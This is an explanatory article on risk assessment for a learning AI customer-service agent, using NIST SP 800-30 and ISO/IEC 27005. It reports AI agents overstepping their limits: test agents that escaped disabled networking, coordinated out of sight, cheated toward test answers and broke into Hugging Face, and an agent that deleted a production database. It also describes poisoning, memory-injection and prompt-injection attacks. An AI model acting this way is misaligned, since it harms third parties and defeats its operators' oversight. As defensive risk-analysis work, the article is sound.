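A list that someone compiles once a year will soon be wrong. NIST's revised guide to system plans, SP 800-18, therefore encourages organisations to keep the information in these plans in machine-readable form and collect it automatically. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Updates System-Plan Guidance for Security, Privacy, Supply Chain Risk*, the plans cover assets, authorisation boundaries, connected systems, data flows and responsible staff, and NIST expects dashboards built on them to reduce the need for "static, point-in-time documentation". For example, an organisation could automatically copy the permissions of the agent's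 account into the inventory every night.

Automation works only for systems the shop knows it has. Megas and colleagues warn that suppliers increasingly build AI into existing products, where it can be hard to identify. Suppose an update makes the shop's help-desk software summarise calls with a language model, and the agent reads the summaries. A second model would then influence the agent's answers, but the inventory might still list only a help-desk program.

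NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft by Megas and colleagues in November 2026, according to the project page, *Cyber AI Profile*. NIST has also been developing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the intended uses, and slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) name a separate document for agentic systems.

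### Who owns a risk that a supplier can change

A risk owner needs both accountability and authority, but with the agent these may lie with different people. The head of customer service answers for wrongful refunds, the IT department manages the agent's memory, and the supplier decides when to replace the underlying model. If the shop assigns risks by component, nobody at the shop can own the risk of a bad model update, because nobody there controls the model.

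Assigning risk owners by permission works better. Whoever can grant or withdraw the AI agent's permission to issue refunds owns the risk of wrongful refunds, whatever causes them. The head of customer service can't stop the supplier from updating the model, but she can switch refunds off while her staff test the new version. She keeps that authority when the model is fine-tuned. It doesn't automatically extend to new tools, so a request to let the agent change delivery addresses should name a risk owner before anyone approves it.

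Contracts can divide the remaining responsibilities. Participants at NIST's May workshop pointed out that model providers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the records and repairs a customer needs after an incident. ExecutiveGov reports that they wanted contracts to cover audit rights, notice of incidents and the preservation of evidence. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that they wanted clear responsibilities across vendors. For an adaptive system, the shop would also want notice before each model update and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

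The deadline for notice matters as much as the duty to give it. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach by one of its agents 84 days after it happened, and that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A shop notified that late would have six days to save its evidence.

ISO/IEC treats a contract as a way of sharing risk, but notes that how far the risk is shared can depend on how reliable and clear the arrangement is. If a faulty update costs the shop £6,000 and the supplier has capped its liability at £400, the shop bears £5,600. A small customer may be unable to negotiate, but it can still read the terms of service for data ownership and permitted uses, as Megas and colleagues advise. It can also ask the questions that Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions* derives from SP 800-18: whether the supplier keeps a current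 inventory, documents its data flows, assigns owners to its controls and tracks changes to its architecture. If the answers are poor, the shop can limit what the agent may do or choose another supplier.

### Harm to people outside the organisation

Suppose the agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly refuses 500 refunds of £20 in one month. Customers lose £10,000 and the shop keeps it. If the shop's only recorded objective is to keep refund costs down, the error helps meet that objective.

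This awkward result arises because ISO/IEC defines risk by an organisation's objectives. Its notes describe information security risk as the potential for threats to "cause harm to an organization", and define a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives. Harm to a customer therefore enters the assessment through the shop's objectives, such as obeying consumer law, protecting its reputation or treating customers fairly. Assessors can include it through the external context, which includes the needs of interested parties, through the clause 6 heading on those parties' requirements, or through risk criteria drawn from laws and policies, but someone has to write the objective down.

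SP 800-30 doesn't need this step because its definition of impact already includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. It also includes threats directed through one organisation against another. The shop's assessors would score the customers' £10,000 as harm to individuals even if the shop never paid any of it back. A company using ISO/IEC 27005 could adopt these categories without changing the rest of its process.

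Neither guide settles whether every wrong answer is an information security issue. SP 800-30 is about threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, though its examples of threats include machine errors. A refused refund clearly fits if someone has corrupted the agent's memory, but less well if the model has simply misread the policy. A technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions, as MeriTalk notes in describing NIST's workshop report. The shop's scope statement should therefore specify whether wrong answers count and, if they don't, who assesses them.

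The people who could be harmed also change as the agent does. A tool for redirecting parcels affects neighbours and couriers. A memory that stores gift messages may hold details about recipients who have never visited the shop's website. Whenever the assessors update the permissions, they can also update the list of interested parties by checking who each change could affect.

There is some evidence that harm to outsiders occurs in practice. Four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and a TechRadar writer estimates the true number at over 80. By his count, about half reached an outside party. The incidents occurred in training and testing, often with unusually capable models, so the proportion is a poor guide to the risk from shop agents. They still show why an assessment confined to the operator's own losses can miss victims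 who never chose to use the system.

### Assumptions that can fail visibly

Every assessment rests on assumptions, and NIST asks organisations to state them for threats, vulnerabilities, impacts and methods. On an adaptive system, the danger is that an assumption stops being true without anyone noticing. The shop can reduce it by writing each assumption so that a particular observation would prove it wrong:

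| Vague assumption | Testable version | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The model is stable | The supplier changes the model only after 14 days' notice | Replayed test conversations give different results without notice |
| Customers use the agent properly | Fewer than 1% of conversations fall outside the permitted uses | A monthly sample shows a higher share |
| Refunds are under control | The payment system blocks refunds above £50 an order | A test refund of £51 goes through |
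| Memory is harmless | Only the agent's own program can write to its memory | The access log shows another writer |

Each row also needs a named person who looks for the sign and can suspend the part of the assessment that relies on the assumption. Some assumptions are hard to check this way. The shop may assume that its supplier doesn't use customers' conversations to train other models, but it can't observe this directly and must rely on the contract or an audit. NIST recognises that an organisation may tolerate less risk when it is uncertain about an assumption. The shop might therefore keep sensitive conversations away from the supplier.

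### Criteria that outlast the model

Risk criteria are more likely to stay valid than most other parts of the context, because they describe what the organisation cares about. The organisation should give them much of its attention at this stage. ISO27001security, an independent guide to the standards, describes clause 6 of ISO/IEC 27005 as largely about how to determine them.

How long a criterion stays useful depends on its wording. "The agent must answer 95% of the test questions correctly" is tied to a particular set of questions, which will become less relevant as products and policies change. "Wrongful refunds must cost no more than £3,000 a month" applies to any model, and would apply to human staff too. But it covers only money, so when customers start asking about allergies, the shop has no criterion for how much risk to their health is acceptable.

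ISO/IEC defines risk appetite by type as well as amount, so the shop can set separate criteria for money, privacy and physical safety. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that NIST, in its draft, also asks organisations to include AI-specific risks in their formal statements of risk appetite and tolerance. A useful default is to treat any new type of harm as unacceptable until its owner has set a criterion, because a developer can connect a tool in an afternoon but the directors may not meet until the following month. NIST observes that risk management usually moves more slowly for a whole organisation than for a single system.

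Criteria also have to account for combined losses across systems. If the shop runs five agents and each is allowed to lose up to £3,000 a month, all five can meet their criteria while the shop loses £15,000 a month. The NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) recommends feeding technology risk registers (lists of identified risks) into a single risk profile for the enterprise. The directors could then set a limit on the total loss and divide it among the agents.

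How often to revisit the criteria is a matter of judgement. Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, a law firm's commentary on the NIST draft, advise triggering reviews of risk appetite more often. That makes sense when an agent gains a new use. But if the shop raises its limit to £4,000 in the same week that losses reach £3,500, the limit no longer restrains losses. Reviewing the criteria separately from the results, and recording the reason for each change, makes it easier to spot when this happens.

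### The same scope written twice

The shop's assessors could define the agent by its version:

> This assessment covers release 4 of the customer-service agent, which uses the supplier's model as fine-tuned on 1 March and the shop's prompt of the same date.

Or they could define it by what it may do:

> This assessment covers every release of the agent that runs under its dedicated account. The account can read orders and the returns policy, write to the agent's memory, and refund the card used for the purchase, up to £50 an order and £5,000 a day. The payment system enforces both limits. The permitted uses are questions about orders, deliveries and returns. The scope lapses if anyone adds a permission, raises a limit or lets a new group of people write to anything the agent reads.

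On 1 April, the shop fine-tunes the model and deploys release 5, so the first statement no longer applies. If each assessment takes six weeks, the shop will never have a current one. The second statement still applies, although the assessors have to test release 5 before relying on their earlier findings about how easily a customer can mislead the model.

On 10 April, a developer gives the agent a tool for sending compensation to any bank account a customer names. If the shop had skipped the April fine-tune and was still using release 4, the first statement would still be true, and a manager could conclude that the assessment covered the new payments. The second statement, which is based on permissions, would stop being true as soon as the agent's account gained permission to send them. Neither assessment covers the new tool, but only the second statement makes this obvious.

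| Change | Scope by version | Scope by permission |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fine-tune | Lapses | Survives, but findings about behaviour need new tests |
| New payment tool | Appears to survive, wrongly | Lapses, as it should |

The assessors could fix the first statement by including every tool in the definition of a release. It would then lapse when the payment tool was added, but it would still lapse every month. If they recorded the scope by permission and the test results by release, the scope would not lapse every month. Whether the law would treat the changed agent as a new system is a separate question.

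Defining scope by permission restrains what the agent does more effectively than what it tells people. The agent needs no new permission to give the wrong answer about a nut allergy. Broad permissions also define scope poorly. "May use a web browser" or "may run code" can cover thousands of different actions, and a payment provider may add functions to a connection the agent already has. The scope statement should therefore describe effects, such as refunding the original card, instead of naming a tool.

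An enforced limit can still leave an unacceptable risk. If genuine refunds come to £4,000 a day, the shop can't set its daily cap much below £5,000. That cap allows up to £150,000 of refunds in a thirty-day month, fifty times the £3,000 in wrongful refunds that the shop will tolerate. To find out how much of the £150,000 is at risk, the assessors have to consider who might misuse the agent, and how.

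## Can the threats to and from a learning system be listed?

The fraudster is the obvious threat to the shop's refund budget, but an employee, the supplier or the agent itself could also cause a loss. With the risk factors from SP 800-30, the shop's assessors might start their list like this:

| Threat source | Threat event | Vulnerability | Predisposing condition | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
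| Fraudster with many accounts | Gives top ratings to conversations that ended in refunds without returns | The shop doesn't check who gave the ratings | Monthly fine-tuning on customers' ratings | The next version refunds too readily, for everyone |
| The same fraudster | Plants a false promise in the agent's memory | Memory doesn't separate customers' claims from policy | Memory lasts from one conversation to the next | Refunds the shop doesn't owe |
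| Stranger who writes a product review | Hides an instruction to the agent in the review | The model can't reliably tell instructions from other text | The agent reads outsiders' text and can issue refunds | Wrongful refunds, leaked order data |
| Employee who prepares the training data | Picks only the friendliest conversations | Nobody tests whether the new version still refuses what it should | A new version every month | Fewer refusals |
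| Supplier | Replaces the underlying model without notice | The shop doesn't replay its test conversations | Dependence on one supplier | Instructions in the prompt stop working as intended |
| The agent | Edits an order record so that a refund goes through | Its account can edit more than its task requires | Training rewards satisfied customers | False records, refunds nobody approved |

Assessors can fill in such rows for an adaptive system much as they would for any other, but it is harder to know whether the list is complete and whether it will still be correct after the next fine-tune.

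### Attacks on what the agent learns

Collecting more ratings may not protect the shop from poisoned training data, because an attacker may not need to control a sizeable share of the data to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents designed to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred of these documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

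The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data, and again the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. But gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the work doesn't show how many examples it would take to teach something subtler, such as favouring one kind of refund story, so the shop can't treat 250 as a threshold. Even so, doubling the number of honest ratings, which halves the fraudster's share, may do little to reduce his influence. Checking who gave the ratings is probably a better defence than collecting more of them.

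Poisoning the agent's memory is quicker, because the fraudster doesn't have to wait for a fine-tune. Dong, Xu and colleagues showed in 2025, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, that he doesn't need direct access to the memory. They attacked agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, using only messages that an ordinary user could send. The agents saved these exchanges and retrieved them as examples when another user asked something similar. On average, more than 95% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted records produced the attacker's intended result in more than 70% of the later requests he targeted.

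Those agents shared one memory among all their users, which let one person's entries affect another's answers. If the shop keeps a separate memory for each customer, the fraudster can still cheat the shop through his own account, but he can't use the memory to interfere with anyone else's orders. The separation still works after a fine-tune because the program that retrieves the memory enforces it.

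In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for its task, such as a review or a web page. Companies and research groups that answered a NIST request for information ranked this as the leading threat to AI agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Several argued that an agent needs at least one fixed safeguard outside the model, such as the shop's refund cap. One filing cited attacks that researchers had adapted to particular defences, which got past those defences more than 90% of the time. Some of the companies sell security products, so their ranking isn't neutral, but the case for a safeguard outside the model doesn't depend on that ranking.

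The three kinds of attack also differ in how long their effects last. An injected instruction normally affects one conversation, unless the agent saves it. A false memory stays until someone deletes it. Poisoned ratings can affect every customer for as long as the shop uses the model version trained on them, and the harm may carry over if next month's fine-tune starts from the same weights.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

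NIST (2026) lists AI security projects, including *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a classification of these attacks that it published in 2025. It covers predictive systems, such as spam filters, and generative ones, such as the shop's agent. For each, it sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems, the main groups are supply-chain attacks (which include poisoned data and models), direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

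The taxonomy fits the first half of SP 800-30's chain. Attackers' goals correspond to an adversary's intent, and their capabilities and knowledge correspond to an adversary's capability. Its classes of attack are threat events, and its mitigations are candidate controls. The assessors still have to work out whether anyone would target this shop, which of its predisposing conditions matter, and how much money it could lose.

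AI 100-2 can serve as a checklist to guard against forgotten rows. One attacker capability it lists is control over some of the training data. The shop's assessors may think that only employees have this control, until they remember that customers supply the ratings. Because the capability depends on access, the answer to who has it stays the same if attackers invent a new way of writing poisoned examples, but changes when the shop starts training on a new source of data.

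Attackers also respond to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. They may wait, choose a less protected target, use more resources or change their method. If the shop caps refunds at £50 an order, the fraudster may open more accounts and ask for £45 on each. A new control is therefore a reason to review the threat list, even if the agent hasn't changed. AI 100-2 covers only attacks, so it is less help with the employee who picks friendly conversations.

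### Harm without an attacker

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the new examples are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of 330 harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 16.1% afterwards. Newer models may be less affected, but the shop can't assume that its own fine-tuning is safe just because its conversations are polite.

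Fine-tuning can also spread bad behaviour beyond the task in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the code in the training examples was just as flawed, but the user had asked for flawed code for a security class.

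These training examples were harmful, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary conversations. It matters for the shop because it undermines the assumption that bad training data about refunds can only affect refunds. Assessors who assumed this would not think to retest how the agent handles customers' addresses after a month of lax refund decisions. Given the experiment, they should include at least a few questions about such unrelated tasks in their tests.

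The ratings can do harm even if every customer is honest. Suppose 2% of the agent's conversations end in a refund that the shop doesn't owe. Customers give the top rating to 90% of those conversations and to 45% of the others, and the shop fine-tunes only on top-rated ones. The share of conversations with wrongful refunds in the training data is then

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.45) ≈ 3.9%

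Customers are twice as likely to give a top rating to conversations with a wrongful refund. If each new version reproduces the pattern in its training data, the odds of a wrongful refund therefore double each time, and the share rises from 2% to 3.9% after one month, 7.5% after two and 14% after three. Fine-tuning rarely copies its data so exactly, but ratings that favour a mistake will tend to make it more common.

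OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes how the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

In SP 800-30's generic model, the chain ends with the impact. With the shop's ratings, the impact (a customer with an undeserved refund) produces the next training example and so starts another chain. Assessors can still describe this as a threat scenario that repeats every month. NIST also recommends considering whether a harm could occur only once or repeatedly during the assessment period, and suggests graphs when sources, events and impacts have many connections.

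The non-adversarial threat sources in SP 800-30 only partly describe these cases. NIST lists human errors, structural failures of the organisation's own equipment and software, and disasters or failures outside its control. A supplier's bad update fits the last category well. "Human error" fits the employee who forgot to test the new version, but her choice of training examples may have followed the shop's instructions exactly. Structural failure suggests something that wears out, runs out of resources or meets conditions it was not built for, which does not describe a fine-tuned model that gives refunds too readily because its training rewarded doing so.

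NIST's general definition of a threat source is wider than its list of categories. The definition includes "a situation and method that may accidentally exploit a vulnerability", which covers a monthly fine-tune on biased ratings. The guide therefore allows a row for the fine-tune, but an assessor who works down the list could easily miss it. The simplest remedy is to enter every routine training run as a possible threat event, whether or not anyone has made a mistake.

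### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, although no person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages. For many of these runs, OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents or internet access, but the agents found ways to get both.

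The heavy use crashed the package store on 4 July. OpenAI's security team closed a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, the agents were exchanging messages again by a different method. Over the next few days, they found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, used previously unknown flaws to take control of servers there and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

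The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI had given them 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had read online that the scoring also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check this, and the intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores.

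Training also contributed. In a training run used to produce the model mainly responsible, OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files, became more common, and concluded that the training had reinforced it. As with the shop's refund ratings, but on a far more dangerous scale, the training rewarded results, and the agents got better at obtaining them in ways nobody had intended.

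Hugging Face's staff also found no sign of malice. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had proceeded somewhat cautiously. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The explanation of how the behaviour developed in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

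The incident can be written as a chain:

| Factor | At OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Threat source | OpenAI's agents |
| Threat event | Unauthorised access to OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems |
| Vulnerabilities | Software flaws, exposed credentials, poor communication inside OpenAI |
| Predisposing conditions | Reduced safeguards during testing, shared infrastructure, tasks that may have had no solution |
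| Impact | Control of another company's servers and access to some of its private data |

Poor communication counts as a vulnerability because NIST includes weaknesses in how an organisation is run as well as in its computers. One team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who led the response on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs of this kind. An assessor could have found the poor communication without predicting anything about AI.

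### Who gave the instruction?

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called events of this kind "control incidents" in their voluntary practices. In a control incident, AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the agents' task or keep them under human oversight. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A "near-miss" is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

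The definition separates three wrongful refunds that would look identical in the shop's accounts. If a hidden instruction in a review causes the refund, the shop has been attacked. If an employee writes the wrong returns period into the prompt, the agent has followed its operator's instructions, and the fault is human error. If the agent edits an order record without being told to, in order to make a refund go through, this could be a control incident. The National Law Review notes that the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

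The National Law Review distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which the AI system is the target, from control incidents, in which it is the source. NIST has proposed a similar division between attacks on AI and harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk reports that NIST is also considering dividing its revised guidance on incident response this way, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

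A control incident can be much less serious than a "loss of control". Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, use that term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with consequences that may be catastrophic. An agent that edits one order record has not caused a loss of control in this sense, though the shop would want to know why it happened.

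Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the fraudster's ratings make the agent careless about returns, and the new version also starts giving out other customers' addresses. The fraudster caused these disclosures but didn't ask for them and may not know about them. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent paused over whether it was allowed to run code on the company's systems, and another agent then posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. That instruction came from neither OpenAI nor an outside attacker, so the action seems to count as uninstructed, unless another agent can be an "adversarial source".

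The TechRadar columnist objects that the definition leaves out agents that an attacker has manipulated by injection or through a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off). Whether someone tampered with an agent makes little difference to a company whose systems it damaged. But the operator needs to know, because filtering reviews might stop an injection and would not correct a habit the agent learned in training. Assessors can address both concerns by listing tampering and learned habits as separate threat sources with the same impact.

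### Is the agent a new kind of threat source?

SP 800-30 has assessors rate adversaries and accidents on different factors, so an assessor who classifies an AI agent as the wrong type of threat may never consider the factors relevant to it.

The agents at OpenAI fit none of the existing types well. They were as capable as skilled attackers, since they found and combined previously unknown flaws in several systems. Unlike failing disks, the agents found another route when the security team closed one, which is close to what NIST calls threat shifting. If OpenAI had treated its agents as software that might fail, it could have estimated how often they crash or give wrong answers and still not considered what they could do to another company's servers.

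But the agents were not adversaries in the usual sense either. NIST describes adversaries as people, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its computers, and the agents were trying to pass a test. Before July, an assessor would probably have rated their intent to harm Hugging Face as very low, which would have reduced the estimated likelihood of an event that then took place.

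Many security professionals prefer to treat agents as insiders because agents, like employees, have legitimate access that they can misuse. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* takes this view and describes a May incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. During a routine task, an AI agent encountered mismatched credentials and deleted the company's production database and backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

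Preventing that does not require a new category, because a rule that nobody, human or AI, can delete a database and its backups without a second person's approval would have been enough. The October practices also rely heavily on familiar measures such as minimal access rights and tamper-resistant logs. "Human error" is a good description of much of what happened in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed. TechRadar reports that the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation.

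A new category could even do harm if it drew attention away from such errors, since managers are more comfortable reporting that an AI went rogue than that nobody had checked the network settings.

Still, the insider comparison has limits. An organisation can interview an employee, and her colleagues don't all share her faults, whereas copies of a model do. OpenAI's agents also pooled their discoveries across tests that were meant to be separate. A fine-tune can quickly change the behaviour of every copy. An insider assessment that assumes one person with stable habits would miss these problems.

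Agents that can run code or access many systems seem to justify a separate type of threat source. SP 800-30 permits this because organisations may define their own risk models. Assessors would rate such an agent's capability as they would an attacker's, and its access as they would an insider's. Instead of rating intent, they would ask what behaviour its training and task reward, and what shortcuts would earn the same reward. These ratings apply to a particular version of the model, so assessors would need to review them after each fine-tune or supplier update.

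For the shop's agent, which can only read orders, write notes and issue small refunds, the existing types are probably enough. The threat in the agent's row of the shop's list is possible only if the agent's account can edit order records. The shop can remove that permission, and would then have little need to work out what the agent might be trying to do.

### Starting from assets, events or permissions

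The choice between ISO/IEC 27005's asset-based and event-based approaches affects which of these threats the assessors are likely to notice:

| Case | Starting from assets | Starting from events |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned ratings | Likely to turn up if the inventory includes the ratings | Likely to turn up when assessors ask how a fraudster could profit |
| Instruction hidden in a review | Easy to miss, because reviews belong to the website and not the agent | Likely to turn up if assessors consider people who never talk to the agent |
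| Harmless data that weakens refusals | Likely to turn up when assessors ask what could damage the fine-tuned weights | Easy to miss, because nobody wants this to happen |
| Hugging Face intrusion, seen from OpenAI | Easy to miss, because the victim's servers are not OpenAI's assets | Likely to turn up only if the sources include OpenAI's own agents |
| The same intrusion, seen from Hugging Face | Exposed credentials and weak servers turn up whoever the intruder is | An ordinary outside attacker would lead assessors to much the same weaknesses |

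An operator that relies on its asset inventory can therefore overlook the people its agent might harm. The choice of approach matters less to a potential victim, which has to protect the same credentials from human and AI intruders. The event-based approach works badly for fine-tuning accidents because they involve no one with a motive, so the shop would need both approaches to cover its own list.

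With SP 800-30's vulnerability-oriented analysis, the shop's assessors could instead begin with the predisposing condition that the agent can issue refunds and ask what might make it issue a wrong one. The answers fall under a few headings: someone tells it to, someone plants false information in its memory, its training has changed, the supplier's model has changed, or it has found a shortcut. The assessors can't list in advance all the new tricks that will keep appearing under each heading, but the headings should last until the shop gives the agent a new permission or lets new people supply what it reads or learns from.

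A list built this way passes both tests for the shop, provided the assessors review the headings when permissions or sources change and the examples under them after each fine-tune. It also shows how much of the £150,000 in monthly refunds is at risk. A hidden instruction, a poisoned version and an honest mistake in training could each use up whatever is left of the £5,000 daily cap after genuine refunds. It is much harder to establish how likely they are to do so.

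## Can likelihood and risk level be estimated while the system changes?

Under SP 800-30, assessors rate the chance that a harmful event starts, then the chance that it does harm once started, and then combine the two ratings into an overall likelihood. Assessors must also estimate likelihood in the risk analysis stage of ISO/IEC 27005, so the difficulties are much the same in both frameworks.

Under NIST SP 800-30, assessors use the adversary's capability, intent and targeting to estimate how likely an attack is to start. For accidents, they use historical evidence and other data. The chance that either causes harm depends on the system's vulnerabilities, predisposing conditions and controls. If assessors find no vulnerability or predisposing condition for an event, they rate harm as very unlikely and set the event aside until a later assessment. For an adaptive system, somebody has to review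 those events whenever the system changes, because the change may have introduced a vulnerability that makes harm more likely.

### The scales and the risk table

Every likelihood refers to a stated period, such as the next six months. NIST provides scales with five bands, which assessors can express in words, as scores from 0 to 100 or as scores from 0 to 10. The scale for accidents also gives frequencies:

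| Band | Score out of 100 | An attacker is ... to start the event | An accident happens ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | almost certain | more than 100 times a year |
| High | 80–95 | highly likely | 10 to 100 times a year |
| Moderate | 21–79 | somewhat likely | 1 to 10 times a year |
| Low | 5–20 | unlikely | less than once a year, but more than once in ten years |
| Very low | 0–4 | highly unlikely | less than once in ten years |

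Impact has the same five bands. A minor financial loss is low, a significant one moderate and a major one high, and each organisation can attach its own sums of money to these words. A second table then turns overall likelihood and impact into a level of risk:

| Impact | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High or very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
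| High | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

Assessors can fill in these scales for the shop's agent in an afternoon. Whether the answers stay true depends on what each estimate takes as fixed:

| Estimate | What it takes as fixed | What could change it at the shop |
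|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone tries | Attackers' capability, intent and targeting | Fraudsters share a trick that works |
| Frequency of accidents | The future will resemble the record | A new model version every month |
| Chance of harm per attempt | The model, its memory and its controls | A fine-tune or a new kind of memory |
| Impact | Permissions and refund limits | A new payment tool |
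| Level of risk | The scales and the combining rule | A new assessor with a different rule |

The chance of harm per attempt is the least reliable of these on an adaptive system because it depends on the parts that change most often. It is also hard to measure. If successful attacks happen once every five years on average, the shop will have fine-tuned its model sixty times before it can expect to see one, so its own history provides almost no evidence about the version in use.

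The shop can simulate attacks instead, but small tests give imprecise estimates. If 2 of 100 simulated attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The next fine-tune produces a different model, so the shop has to test again.

### A year of poisoning attempts

Suppose fraudsters try to poison the agent's ratings or memory ten times a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of doing harm. The expected number of harmful attempts in a year is

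10 × 0.02 = 0.2

If the attempts are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one harmful attempt is

1 − exp(−0.2) ≈ 18%

After three months, the shop gives the agent a new kind of memory that draws on all customers' conversations, and the chance of harm per attempt rises to 8%. A quarter of the year's attempts happen before the change and three quarters after it, so the expected number becomes

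10 × (0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.08) = 0.65

and the chance of at least one harmful attempt is 1 − exp(−0.65), or about 48%. The January estimate of 18% was correct for the system that the assessors examined. As a forecast for the year it was thirty percentage points too low. If they assess the agent again in April, the chance for the following twelve months is 55%, because the higher rate now applies throughout.

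The assumption of independence matters too. Suppose 2% is instead the chance that the agent has a flaw that every attempt would exploit. The expected number of harmful attempts is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one is only 2%, and if it happens, all ten attempts succeed. A shop that could absorb one loss but not ten would care about the difference. The real case is probably between these two, since all the agent's conversations use the same model but the version changes each month. NIST recognises the general problem and advises organisations that add risks together to consider whether one risk makes another more likely.

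### How the change appears on the risk table

If the shop reads the percentages as scores out of 100, the overall likelihood rises from 18 (low) to 48 (moderate). If a successful poisoning would cause a significant financial loss, the level of risk also rises from low to moderate. If the loss would be minor, the risk stays low, even though the chance of harm has more than doubled.

NIST warns that its scores are not probabilities. Assessors assign a "likelihood score" from evidence, experience and judgement, and the numbers have no fixed meaning outside the assessment. The scale for accidents shows that the scores can't be percentages. Its moderate band covers scores from 21 to 79 and frequencies from one to ten events a year, but the chance of at least one event in a year is 63% at an average of one a year and over 99.9% at an average of ten. The scale also puts both 0.2 and 0.65 events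 a year in the low band, whereas the shop's reading of the percentages put 0.2 in low and 0.65 in moderate.

The bands that convert scores into levels such as moderate or high can also vary. A score of 75 would be high under the example bands in the main text of NIST SP 800-30, but moderate under those in its appendix. An organisation may use either set or its own, so the shop should include the bands in the scales it fixes before its first assessment.

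### Faults in the tables

Some of the difficulty in estimating likelihood arises for any system, with or without AI. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* criticises the table that NIST offers to combine the likelihood that an attack starts with the likelihood that it then does harm. If an attack is moderately likely to start and very likely to do harm once started, the table rates the overall likelihood as high. This makes the harm more likely than the attack that causes it, which is impossible if both ratings use the same scale. Seven of the table's 25 cells have this fault.

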